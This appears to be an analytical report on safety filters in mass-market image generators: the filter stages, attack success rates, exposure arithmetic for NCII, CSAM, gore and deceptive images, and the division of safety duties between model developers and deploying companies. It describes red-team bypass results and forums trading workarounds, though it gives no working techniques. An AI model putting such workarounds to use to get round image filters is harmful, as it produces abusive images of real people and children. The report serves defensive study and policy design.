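# Deployer responsibility for safety filters in mass-market image generators

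## How image generators are filtered and who supplies them

An image generator is software that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, or changes a picture that the user uploads. Its model has learned from a very large number of images and, without a filter, will attempt almost anything a prompt describes. Companies that offer image generators to the public therefore add a safety filter. The filter is everything that keeps the product from returning prohibited images: refusals that the developer trains into the model, and checks on prompts, uploads and finished pictures.

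For some years, image generators were mostly specialist tools that people sought out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that helped change this. It was far more capable than the company's earlier DALL·E 3 models, and it could produce photorealistic pictures and start from a user's own photo. Today the largest generators are built into chatbots, search engines, social networks, office software and phones.

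### The main products in late 2026

OpenAI's image generator is part of ChatGPT. Version 2.5 was released to users on every tier in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists version 2.6. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says it generates more than 3 billion images a week, including those requested by other companies' software.

Nano Banana is Google's family of image models. Google's *Nano Banana 2* announcement covers Google Ads, the creative tool Flow and the services Google sells to software companies. The same model is the default in the Gemini app and is available through Google Search. *Google rolls out Nano Banana 2 as default AI image tool* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the rollout added 141 countries and territories in Search. Google Photos got Nano Banana editing earlier (Marzan, 2025, *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos*).

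Meta released its own model, Muse Image, in July 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the model is available in the Meta AI app, Instagram and WhatsApp, and is due to follow in Facebook, Messenger and Meta's advertising tools. Users can send the resulting images straight to a chat, story or feed. Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2.5 is now the default in Bing Image Creator and for OneDrive's main image-editing functions, and it also works in PowerPoint, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026).

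Apple's Image Playground comes with the operating systems of iPhones, iPads and Macs. Earlier versions made cartoons and illustrations. PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) reported in June that the iOS 27 version would make photorealistic pictures on Apple's servers, and AppleInsider (2026) reported that its release was planned for the autumn. Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, is another mass-market image generator.

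### What the filters are supposed to stop

Four categories of images matter most here. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, including, in many jurisdictions, wholly synthetic ones. Graphic violence covers gore, torture and mutilation. Deceptive images of real people could be mistaken for photographs and show someone doing or suffering something that never happened.

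Companies' own lists run longer. OpenAI sorts its safety tests into nine groups, among them hate, extremism and self-harm.

A checker needs different information for each category. The picture alone is enough to identify gore and usually a sexual image of a child, although the apparent age of a drawn or synthetic person can be hard to judge. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is abusive because the person shown is real and did not agree, which a checker can't establish from the image itself. To identify a deceptive image, a checker also needs to know what actually happened.

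### One request, from prompt to picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model, gives the fullest public account of what happens after a user uploads a photo to a chatbot and types an instruction. Other companies arrange the steps differently, but each step has much the same limits everywhere.

Filtering starts with the prompt. Before the image model runs, a language model compares the request with the company's policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules. This check is fast and takes little compute, but it can only predict the picture from the words. It will therefore allow some bland prompts that produce objectionable pictures and refuse some alarming ones that have a legitimate purpose, such as a nurse's request for a diagram of a wound.

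Uploads go through separate checks, including two for CSAM. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with those of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that this works even after someone has resized or compressed the file, but can only find images already catalogued. To detect new material, companies use classifiers, models that estimate whether an image belongs to a category. OpenAI runs both tools on uploads, using a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation.

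Neither tool helps with a holiday photo of a clothed adult, because the photo itself is harmless. The problem is the accompanying instruction, which may also look innocent on its own. OpenAI therefore also analyses the upload and the prompt together to find malicious edits. No check can determine from the file whether the person in it consented.

In many products, another model then rewrites the prompt. When a chat model calls OpenAI's image tool through the API, the chat model automatically revises the user's wording, and OpenAI returns the revised text with the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that searches the web and expands a basic prompt into a researched one. 9to5Mac reports that Muse Image also interprets the prompt, searches the web and plans before it generates an image. According to Tarre, Nano Banana 2 can use pictures from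 web search when it renders a specific subject.

A check on the user's prompt may not cover the text that the image model receives, because the prompt can be rewritten first. The rewritten version can contain details the user didn't ask for, and a web search can bring in a photograph of a real person that the user didn't upload. OpenAI runs a second check on all text and images entering the image tool, which should catch whatever the rewriting added, to the extent that the check is accurate.

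The image model runs next, and its training is also part of the filter. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to keep explicit material out of the training data. How much this stage protects the user varies greatly by subject. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images through the whole system. Sunburst, the more precise of its two version 2.5 models, returned a harmless picture for 90.4% of political prompts but only 10.4% of sexual ones, and the system blocked another 89.1% of the sexual ones. Some of those blocked requests never reached the image model, so the figures don't measure what it would have drawn. Still, the checks around the model provided nearly all of the protection users got against sexual content.

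The output check is the only one that examines the finished picture, so it can detect nudity, blood or an apparent child whatever the prompt. It cannot establish that a naked figure is somebody's colleague. Nor can it establish that a rally never took place, since a good fake press photo has nothing wrong with it as a picture.

If the picture passes the filters, the product delivers it, often with marks of its origin. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Apple has promised to add SynthID to Image Playground pictures as well. These marks help viewers recognize that a picture is synthetic, but they don't prevent the product from generating harmful pictures, such as a fake nude of a real person.

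The final stage is the log of stored requests, which lets a company spot patterns that no single request would show, such as a user rephrasing a refused request twenty times. OpenAI does this kind of after-the-fact monitoring, and in its work against biological misuse it also uses human reviewers and suspends some accounts. By then the user already has the picture, and most of these companies can't see what happens to it after it is downloaded. Meta is an exception when the picture is posted to Instagram or Facebook, because it also runs those platforms.

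### Three kinds of failure

A bypass is a request that obtains a prohibited image despite a filter. Bypasses are usually thought of as deliberate, and OpenAI's test roughly measures deliberate attempts. Of all its challenging prompts, 1.09% got a prohibited image past every layer of the system built on Sunburst, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. The difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the figures do not show how often such prompts occur in ordinary use.

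A separate problem occurs when a user asks for something permitted and gets gore or nudity back. This user has no hostile intent and may be a child doing homework. A test built from hostile prompts gives little information about how often this happens, because the relevant prompts are the ordinary ones that make up nearly all the traffic.

These two can be hard to tell apart. Mindgard, a British AI security start-up, altered a prompt that people had been sharing as a joke, and ChatGPT returned sexualised and graphically violent pictures, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). Malwarebytes noted that OpenAI had classifiers in front of the generator and a reasoning model behind it, and that neither stopped the request. The researchers changed the prompt deliberately, so this counts as a bypass. But the prompt appeared harmless, and an ordinary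 user could plausibly write something like it by accident. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

Some products lack a relevant filter altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta launched Muse Image, it let users apply AI edits to photos that other people had posted on public Instagram accounts, without requiring those people's explicit permission. The product's other checks couldn't enforce a consent rule that didn't exist. A company can also leave a gap by misunderstanding what a filter covers. OpenAI offers software companies a general moderation service that classifies text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI warns that the service is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. A company that missed the warning could wrongly believe that the service checked images for this content.

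An attack success rate measures only the share of deliberate attempts to bypass a filter that succeed. A product with a low rate can still show gore to people who asked for something harmless, such as a birthday card, or have no rule about whose photos a stranger may edit.

### Why photos of real people are a separate problem

Images generated from scratch can show people who don't exist, so they often have no particular victim, although some, such as synthetic CSAM and faked disasters, can still cause serious harm. Editing a photo of a real person involves a specific individual from the start.

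Letting users upload photos also removes a protection that private people used to have. A model working from text alone can reproduce the face of a film star, which appears often in its training data, but not the face of a given schoolteacher. An uploaded photo supplies that face. Blocking celebrities' names doesn't protect the schoolteacher, and the user doesn't have to name anyone.

Better models make this problem worse, and it is hard to engineer out because abusive and legitimate uses depend on the same ability. People want an editor that can change the background without changing the face. Nano Banana 2 can keep up to five characters recognisable through a single workflow, and OpenAI advertises version 2.5 as retaining more of the original's details. OpenAI acknowledges in the same system card that, without safeguards, the added realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including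 sexual ones.

In March 2026, Google opened image generation in the Gemini app to users under 18 but kept image editing for adults (*Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app*, 2026). The same model does both, so the likeliest explanation is that Google considers editing riskier, at least for teenagers, who could alter photos of their classmates.

People can now edit images with these generators inside Google Photos and OneDrive, where they keep their own albums. Those albums include many pictures of friends, relatives and children who never agreed to have their photos edited.

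### Who supplies the model

In this report, the developer is the company that trains the image model, and the deployer is the company that offers a generator to the public inside its own product, whether or not it trained the model. The EU AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly, as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that puts a generator on the market under its own name will often be a "provider" under the Act.

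Often the developer and deployer are the same company, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse Image and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. This also appears to be true of Apple's new Image Playground, whose model an Apple director called "our new generative model". Such a company has no supplier to blame when something goes wrong. It also controls every step, so it can retrain the model if the output check keeps catching the same kind of picture.

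Other companies build in somebody else's model through a paid programming interface, or API. The deployer's software sends each request to the developer's servers and gets back either a picture or a refusal. Apple had a version of this in iOS 26, where, as 9to5Mac describes, Image Playground users could choose ChatGPT styles or write prompts for OpenAI's model directly. That was a partnership between two very large firms. Most buyers take the standard terms, and OpenAI's show how the knowledge splits:

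- OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images, but the buyer can choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive setting.
- When the filter blocks something, the buyer may learn whether this happened at the input or the output, and a broad category such as "sexual" or "violence". OpenAI keeps the classifier's scores and internal labels to itself.
- OpenAI asks the buyer to attach an anonymised identifier for each end user. This is a recommendation, not a requirement, and without it OpenAI has much less to go on in tracing misuse to one person.

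The deployer knows its users and the developer knows its classifiers, so neither has the whole record unless they share information. OpenAI tells companies building on its services that they must ensure their own users comply with the law.

In the remaining arrangement, a company runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. Every request stays in-house and the company has complete control. The only filter that comes with the model is whatever the developer trained into it, and anyone with a copy can remove that. Each check described above exists only if the company builds or buys it. The developer receives no logs and cannot fix copies that other people are running.

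This is more typical of small apps and websites than of large companies. The closest example in a mass-market product is probably Flux.2 Flex, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs that PowerPoint users can select. According to Topedia's *New image generation model Flux.2 Flex in PowerPoint*, it runs on infrastructure that Microsoft controls, and customer data stays there. But Microsoft is hosting a partner's model, and may well have support from the developer that someone downloading a public model would lack.

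One product can mix these arrangements. Microsoft's *PowerPoint* (2026) roadmap entry describes a choice among OpenAI's GPT Image, Black Forest Labs' Flux and Microsoft's own MAI-Image. Users can therefore send the same prompt to models from three developers, each with its own training and refusals.

The mix also changes quickly. In March 2026, The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026) reported that a year earlier Microsoft had relied almost entirely on OpenAI's models to make images for Bing and Copilot. By July, Microsoft's own model was the default in Bing Image Creator. Microsoft AI says that using MAI-Image-2.5 to edit images in PowerPoint cut computing hardware costs by up to 84% compared with GPT-Image-2. Savings that large make further swaps likely, and each swap also replaces the refusals trained into the old model.

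## Estimating exposure and setting a tolerable failure rate

A filter that fails on one in twenty deliberate attempts to bypass it may do little damage in a specialist tool with a thousand users. The same filter could let through hundreds of prohibited images a day in a product that handles millions of daily requests. A deployer therefore needs a rough estimate of its exposure before deciding how good its filter has to be.

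### How many images get through

The basic estimate of daily exposure is the number of requests a day, times the share that seek a prohibited image, times the attack success rate, which is the share of those attempts that succeed.

Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are for prohibited images. If 5% of these attempts succeed, the product generates 500 prohibited images a day, or more than 180,000 a year. To reduce this to one a day, the deployer has to cut the success rate to 0.01%.

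The biggest products are far larger than this. OpenAI's 2026 figure of more than 3 billion images a week is about 430 million a day. For the other chatbots, user counts give a cruder idea of scale. In May 2025 Meta announced a billion monthly users for Meta AI. That October, Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. These counts are more than a year old and include people who never generate images.

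If 0.1% of requests seek prohibited images at both volumes, the daily totals are:

| Requests a day | Attack success rate | Prohibited images a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5% | 500 |
| 10 million | 1% | 100 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1 |
| 430 million | 5% | 21,500 |
| 430 million | 1% | 4,300 |
| 430 million | 0.01% | 43 |

The 5% is an assumption, between OpenAI's own figure of 1.09% and the 13% that the security company White Circle reported for automated attacks on OpenAI's generators, according to Infobae. A deployer will need tens of thousands of test prompts to support a claimed failure rate of 0.01%.

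The share of requests that seek prohibited images is harder to estimate. A log of blocked requests omits the attempts that the filter missed and includes many innocent requests. People have to review a random sample of all requests, including fulfilled ones, to get a better estimate. If 0.1% of requests seek prohibited images, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them.

This share can also vary widely between products. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes an experiment by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and free demos of them. AI Forensics put up image-editing demos that looked ordinary, logged visitors' requests for a week, and returned an error message every time. Of the 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded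 picture. That is about 60% of all requests, or 600 times the share in the worked example.

A language model did the sorting, and the researchers checked only part of its work. Many visitors had presumably come to Hugging Face because better-known products had refused them, so the figure doesn't apply to PowerPoint. But it does suggest that people take abusive requests where they expect them to succeed. If a large product becomes known for a weak filter, the number of attempts will probably rise along with the success rate, and the simple multiplication will give too low an estimate.

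### What happens when people try again

Someone determined to get an image won't stop at the first refusal. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success is slightly over 50% in 14 tries and about 64% (1 − 0.95^20) in 20.

Attempts often aren't independent, though, because a filter tends to give the same result for the same photo and similar wording. In an extreme case, 5% of people might have a request that always works while everyone else has one that never does. The average success rate would still be 5%, but after 20 tries only 5% of people would have an image.

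Learning has the opposite effect. Each refusal gives the user a hint about what to change, so the twentieth attempt may be much better than the first. Suspending the account stops the attempts, at least until the user opens a new one. The 64% is therefore only a reference point. A deployer should measure success per account as well as per request, because most determined users can eventually succeed even when the rate per request is low.

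### What a mass-market product adds

People also copy each other's workarounds. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) describes a Reddit forum where users traded ways around the image rules of ChatGPT and Gemini, until Reddit banned the forum. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, cites a 404 Media article about a Telegram channel where people were jailbreaking Grok "over and over again".

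Failures can increase quickly when users copy a method that gets past the filter. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily attempts in the example use a shared method that works 80% of the time. Those attempts produce 800 images and the other 9,000 produce 450, so the total rises from 500 to 1,250. Because everyone uses the same filter, a method that works for one person will probably work for many others. The deployer's one advantage is that a repair on its own servers also reaches everyone at once.

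Earlier face-swapping software took considerable expertise, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual AI images on the forum 4chan. Most users of a mass-market product now need no technical skill, only a photo, a sentence and an app already on their phone. The range of victims also seems to have widened, since people who aren't celebrities made up 55.78% of the targets in that study. Among the Hugging Face requests, only 3.6% concerned somebody recognisable.

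Some users are children. Since 2023, students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reportedly used AI tools to make sexual images of classmates, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026). In a survey summarised in Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), one in eight teenagers personally knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes.

In a more recent survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Chad Steel of George Mason University, 55.3% said they had created at least one "nudified" image, The Jerusalem Post reports. Steel and colleagues describe a shift away from traditional sexting, so some of these pictures were presumably of the teenagers themselves or of willing partners. The result is also hard to reconcile with Thorn's much lower figure. A deployer shouldn't base an estimate on this survey alone, but it can't assume that its teenage users won't make such images.

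A share button next to the generator increases the harm each image can do. With Meta's Muse Image, for instance, classmates or colleagues may see a picture within minutes of its creation. But much non-consensual sexual material is sent through direct messages or kept in private cloud storage, according to a Google study released in July 2026 and reported by Infobae. Platforms are much less likely to detect it there, so the generator may be the last place to stop it.

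The person shown in an abusive image may never have used the image generator. In a survey of about 7,200 American, British and Australian adults, 7% said they had experienced AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, meaning someone had made or shared such an image of them, or threatened to. Of these, 87% reported some effect on their health, relationships, work or finances, according to HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026). The lead researcher, Nicola Henry, says the true number may be higher because some people never find out.

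Men reported this abuse more than twice as often as women, 10.2% against 3.8%, according to UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images*. By contrast, 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise in the Hugging Face data were women. Blackmail by strangers might explain part of the gap, since 56% of victims said they knew the creator only online. Women reported worse effects, with 42% saying they feared for their safety, compared with 18% of men.

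Politicians are also targets of deepfake pornography. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women, but only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Others appeared on pages that placed their portrait beside a link to an undressing tool, or only in leftover search results.

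None of these people would show up in a count of the deployer's users. They have no account, see no refusal message and may not know which product made the image, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a filter works.

### What a stricter filter costs

The worked example also contains 9.99 million permitted requests a day. With a false block rate of 1%, the filter wrongly blocks 99,900 of them. It correctly blocks about 9,500 prohibited requests, so only about 9% of all blocked requests are prohibited.

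If permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to 1, a filter that stops 95% of prohibited requests and passes 99% of permitted ones would still block more permitted requests than prohibited ones. For even half of its blocks to be correct, the deployer would need to reduce the share of permitted requests it blocks from 1% to about 0.1%.

A single block is therefore weak evidence of abuse. A company that suspended people after one block would suspend roughly ten innocent users for every abuser. Several blocks in a row are better evidence, but a medical illustrator might also trigger the filter repeatedly in an afternoon of ordinary work.

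The classifier returns a score, and the deployer sets the threshold at which the filter blocks. For a given classifier, a lower threshold usually misses fewer prohibited images but blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose lowering it cut the attack success rate from 5% to 1% but doubled the false block rate to 2%. The product would return 400 fewer prohibited images a day and wrongly refuse another 99,900 requests, about 250 for each prohibited image prevented.

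Refusing more legitimate requests in order to block more harmful images is worthwhile if the harmful image is a fake nude of a schoolgirl and the refused users wanted a birthday card, but not if the image is a gory film poster and the refused users include nurses, historians and journalists. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but some trade-off will remain.

Less evidence has been published on over-blocking than on bypasses. In February 2024, Google said its Gemini image generator had become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless prompts. Google also over-blocks deliberately by limiting image editing in Gemini to adults, which stops teenagers from making fake nudes of classmates but also from removing a lamppost from a holiday photo. OpenAI's less restrictive setting for software companies suggests that some customers find the standard filter too strict.

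The definition of a prohibited image can matter as much as the classifier. In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, published a test of "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image. According to International Business Times UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026), the group's definition included software that could show a person in a bikini or lingerie. Apple objected that some of the apps were mainstream editors with legitimate uses and could not make nudes.

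A bikini edit of a colleague's work photo is humiliating, and the victim won't care that it falls short of nudity. But a filter that refused every bikini would also block swimwear shops and people planning a holiday album. A deployer can instead allow swimwear on people the model invented and refuse to add it to uploaded photos of real people. That still blocks some people who want to edit their own pictures, but far fewer than a ban on swimwear would.

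### Why each category needs its own limit

A single success rate for all attempts to generate prohibited images can conceal the worst failures. If 100 of the 10,000 daily attempts seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a product could let through ten of them and still have an overall success rate of 1%, provided it let through only 90 of the other attempts.

The calculation works better if the deployer starts with the largest number of images it could defend in a category and divides by the number of attempts it expects. If it expects 2,000 attempts a day at graphic violence and sets a ceiling of 20 images a day, the filter can fail on 1% of attempts. If it expects 100 attempts a day at CSAM and sets a ceiling of one image in 100 days, the filter must fail on no more than 0.01%. These ceilings are for planning, and the deployer still has to act on every failure it learns about.

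For CSAM, the tolerable failure rate should be as close to zero as testing can support. No such image is permitted on a mass-market product, so the filter can block on fairly weak suspicion. Some parents will have a beach photo refused, but that is a small problem compared with the harm of CSAM. People do request this material, and in the Hugging Face experiment, 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

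The tolerable failure rate for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) should also be very low, because it harms an identifiable person who can't get the image back once a user has downloaded it. A mass-market product can avoid having to determine consent by refusing all sexual edits to photos of real people. This means also refusing the few adults who want sexual pictures of themselves.

Graphic violence is a more mixed case. It has legitimate uses in war reporting, history lessons, medical training and horror films, and adults who ask for gore usually suffer little from seeing it. But if one harmless request in a million returned an image of a mutilated body, about ten users of the example product would see such an image each day, and some of them could be children. The limit for unrequested gore should be much stricter than the limit for deliberate requests, and minors' accounts should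 have the strictest settings.

The harm from a deceptive image depends heavily on how many people see it and when. A fake photo of a closed polling station could do damage on election morning and almost none a month later. Over-blocking also does more harm here, because satire and political criticism often use the faces of real politicians. A deployer could reasonably allow obvious cartoons, block realistic scenes of events that never happened, and tighten the filter before elections. Watermarks are also more useful against deceptive images than for protecting someone depicted in a fake nude.

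### Would abusers simply go elsewhere?

A deployer might object that this effort achieves little because anyone it refuses can open a nudify app or run an open-weight model. Plenty of evidence shows that such tools are easy to find.

In September 2026, AI Forensics discovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. International Business Times Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that, under certain conditions, an app loaded a hidden page for making sexual deepfakes from uploaded photos. One trigger appeared to be installing the app after tapping a Facebook or Instagram advertisement for that feature. Users then bought credits through Apple's or Google's payment systems.

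The researchers found 27 of these apps live on Google Play, with more than 350,000 combined downloads. At one point the network was registering about 30 new app websites a week. After Wired contacted Apple, it removed 19 apps and said the apps had changed after passing review. Google had already removed most of those in its store, and Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts. These removals may not last. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that reports of harmful apps in both app stores recur every few months.

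This network is a small part of the supply. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found that 109 of the 155 face-swapping apps they tested could make non-consensual nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Ten leading nudify websites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months (Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*). Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine image-editing models hosted on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a synthetic person when asked plainly.

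Closing these services may not reduce their use for long. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) cites research in which online communities moved to platforms with weaker moderation, and operators found new payment methods after losing access to the old ones. The Decoder reports that AI Forensics found abuse groups on Telegram reopening under the same name within hours.

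All this shows that a determined abuser has alternatives. It is weaker evidence about someone who tries the idea in an app they already use, gets a refusal, and must decide whether to bother looking further.

Infobae reports that in a Google study from July, about a third of those who admitted making AI nudes said they had been experimenting with the technology, and 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke. According to the study, mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse.

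It appears to draw on the same survey that Hedrih (2026) describes in more detail in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Of 7,231 adults, 3.2% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Creators most often said they were experimenting or showing off, but 22% wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12% wanted money. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners.

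These motives suggest that a large share of creators are casual users, who are the most likely to give up after a refusal. The evidence has some weaknesses. The 3.2% figure represents only about 230 people, so the breakdown by motive depends on small groups. Respondents may also have called something a joke rather than admit that they wanted to hurt an ex-girlfriend. And Google's Trust & Safety researchers took part, according to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, while Google sells image generators and runs an app store. Still, the survey asked people directly about their reasons, which a count of available apps can't show.

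A British survey supports the same conclusion. LiFO's *Ένας στους τέσσερις δεν ανησυχεί για σεξουαλικό deepfake υλικό* reports that one respondent in 20 admitted having made a deepfake, while more than one in ten said they would make one in future. Some people are apparently willing to make one but haven't yet, and an image editor in a chat app removes much of the remaining effort.

Grok provides some evidence of what happens when that effort disappears. It produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*. Specialist nudify sites were already drawing millions of visits a month, so they evidently hadn't met all the demand.

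Friction deters teenagers least. Thorn reports that 70% of the young people who admitted making deepfake nudes had downloaded the tool from their device's app store, so having to install an app didn't put them off. In Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could download dozens of these apps, with or without parental controls. After Apple and Google removed some of the apps from their stores, the copies on the test phones kept working. A filter in ChatGPT or Instagram will probably deter fewer teenagers than it would if the app stores enforced their own rules.

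No study here followed people after a refusal, so the share who go elsewhere is unknown. The objection would succeed only if almost all of them did. In the worked example, cutting the success rate from 5% to 0.01% removes 499 prohibited images a day from the product. If 70% of the people affected got their image from another tool, there would still be about 150 fewer images a day, or nearly 55,000 a year.

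Displacement could also make some cases worse. A few templates in the hidden apps showed sexual violence, including a man holding a knife to a woman's neck, so a person who moves to such an app may produce something crueller than they first intended. A deployer should therefore discount the benefit of a stricter filter somewhat. But the discount is largest for committed abusers, and a mass-market product also reaches many people who would never have looked for a nudify app.

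## Dividing the safety work between developer and deployer

A deployer that rents its model may be unable to meet its own limit on how often its filter fails without the developer's help. The developer trained the model, runs most of the checks and keeps the classifier's scores, while the deployer manages users' accounts and receives their complaints. The two companies should agree on who does which job before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each will have a reason to blame the other.

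### Who can do what

When one company trains the model and runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, that company is responsible for every job in the table. The middle three columns describe a deployer that rents a model through an API, and the last column describes one that runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

| Task | Who can do it (API) | Who sees it failing (API) | Who can repair it (API) | Open-weight model |
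|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training data | Developer | Deployer sees the pictures; developer can trace the cause | Developer | Developer, for the original; deployer can retrain its copy or change models |
| Training refusals | Developer | Developer from tests; deployer from complaints | Developer | As above, and anyone with a copy can remove them |
| Checking prompts | Both | Developer sees scores; deployer sees one user's repeated attempts | Each, for its own check | Deployer |
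| Checking uploads and outputs | Both | Both, in part | Each, for its own check | Deployer |
| Age limits | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Account sanctions | Deployer, for users; developer, for the deployer itself | Deployer; developer too if it receives user identifiers | Deployer | Deployer |
| Handling reports | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, with the developer if the model is at fault | Deployer |
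| Withdrawing a feature | Deployer; developer can also cut off access | Deployer, if old versions of the app still work | Deployer | Deployer, in its own product only |

When a developer rents out a model, only the developer can clean the training data or train the model to refuse unsafe requests. If harmless prompts keep producing gore, the deployer can add an output check to catch the images, but the model will keep generating them. A deployer with an open-weight model can retrain its own copy, but this takes skill and money that the owner of a small app probably lacks.

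Both the developer and the deployer can check prompts, uploads and outputs, and there is a good case for both doing so. A developer's filter has to suit hospitals, film studios and greeting-card apps, while a greeting-card app can refuse far more because few of its customers want gore. But the developer sees requests from many customers and may notice a new bypass before any one deployer does. Microsoft's *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* gives an example of a deployer's check. The company uses PhotoDNA, its tool for recognising known abuse images, to guard against their upload to Bing Image Creator and Copilot.

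Enforcing age limits is the deployer's job because the deployer holds the user accounts. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from letting minors use the service without the consent of a parent or guardian. OpenAI receives requests from the customer's software, so it has no obvious way to check a user's age or a parent's consent itself.

Under the same agreement, OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend an abusive user, and can suspend that user directly if the customer is slow to act. It can also suspend the customer. Microsoft emails customers of its cloud service when it has confirmed abuse, and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. If they don't, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, they may lose access. A few hundred abusers could therefore cause everyone else to lose the feature, so the deployer has a commercial reason to police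 its own users.

A person who finds a fake nude of herself will complain to the company whose name is on the app, if she knows which app made it. That company, the deployer, can ban the user who generated the image and preserve the evidence. It can't retrain the model, so it has to send the developer enough detail to reproduce the failure.

### When a cloud host stands in between

Many companies rent a developer's model from a cloud host, which adds a third party. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and promises customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. That promise is sensible for a hospital or a bank, but it also means that OpenAI, the company best placed to retrain the model, won't see its failures unless Microsoft or the deployer reports them.

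Microsoft's own software searches for signs of recurring misuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models do most of the reviewing, and authorised Microsoft employees look at some flagged material. Certain customers are allowed to opt out of human review and the storage of prompts and outputs for it, although automated checks may continue. If a deployer opts out, its own log could be the only lasting record of what went wrong.

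Deployers can also get open-weight models through a host. Replicate's *Safety checking* describes a service that runs models such as Flux and Stability AI's SDXL for its customers. Replicate switches on a safety checker for people who use the models on its website, but has let companies that use its API disable the checker, which leaves those that do with almost none of Replicate's protection.

### What developers hand over and what they ask for

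Developers usually start with a list of forbidden uses. Google Cloud bans images that facilitate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), material related to child sexual abuse, and anything sexually explicit. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, forbid customers to use its image and video features to reproduce anyone's likeness without that person's express consent. Taken literally, this rules out putting a friend's face on a surprise birthday card. No filter can check for consent, so in practice the rule is mostly used to decide who has broken the terms after someone complains.

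Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services requires customers to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, test their applications thoroughly and continuously, and give users a way to report abuse. It bans non-consensual intimate content "whether or not it is sexually explicit". A company that uses OpenAI's models through Azure must also follow this code.

Customers can often reduce the filter's strength below the default without asking anyone. OpenAI calls its less restrictive setting for images "low". Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (2026) describes a scale from 0, the strictest setting, to 5, with a default of 2. The company suggests trying a higher number if the filter flags content that is appropriate for the customer's purpose.

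Google's Imagen models block content at a medium threshold by default. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, customers can choose to block only at a high threshold, though Google warns that this may produce more objectionable pictures. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the classic version of its developer portal, states that any Azure customer can change the threshold but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" could apply for this approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones.

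Google has a separate setting for pictures of people. Some models, including Imagen 4, generate people of any age by default, but the customer can restrict this to adults or exclude people altogether. A company whose app designs kitchens has no need for pictures of children, and it can remove a good deal of risk by changing this setting, provided someone there knows it exists.

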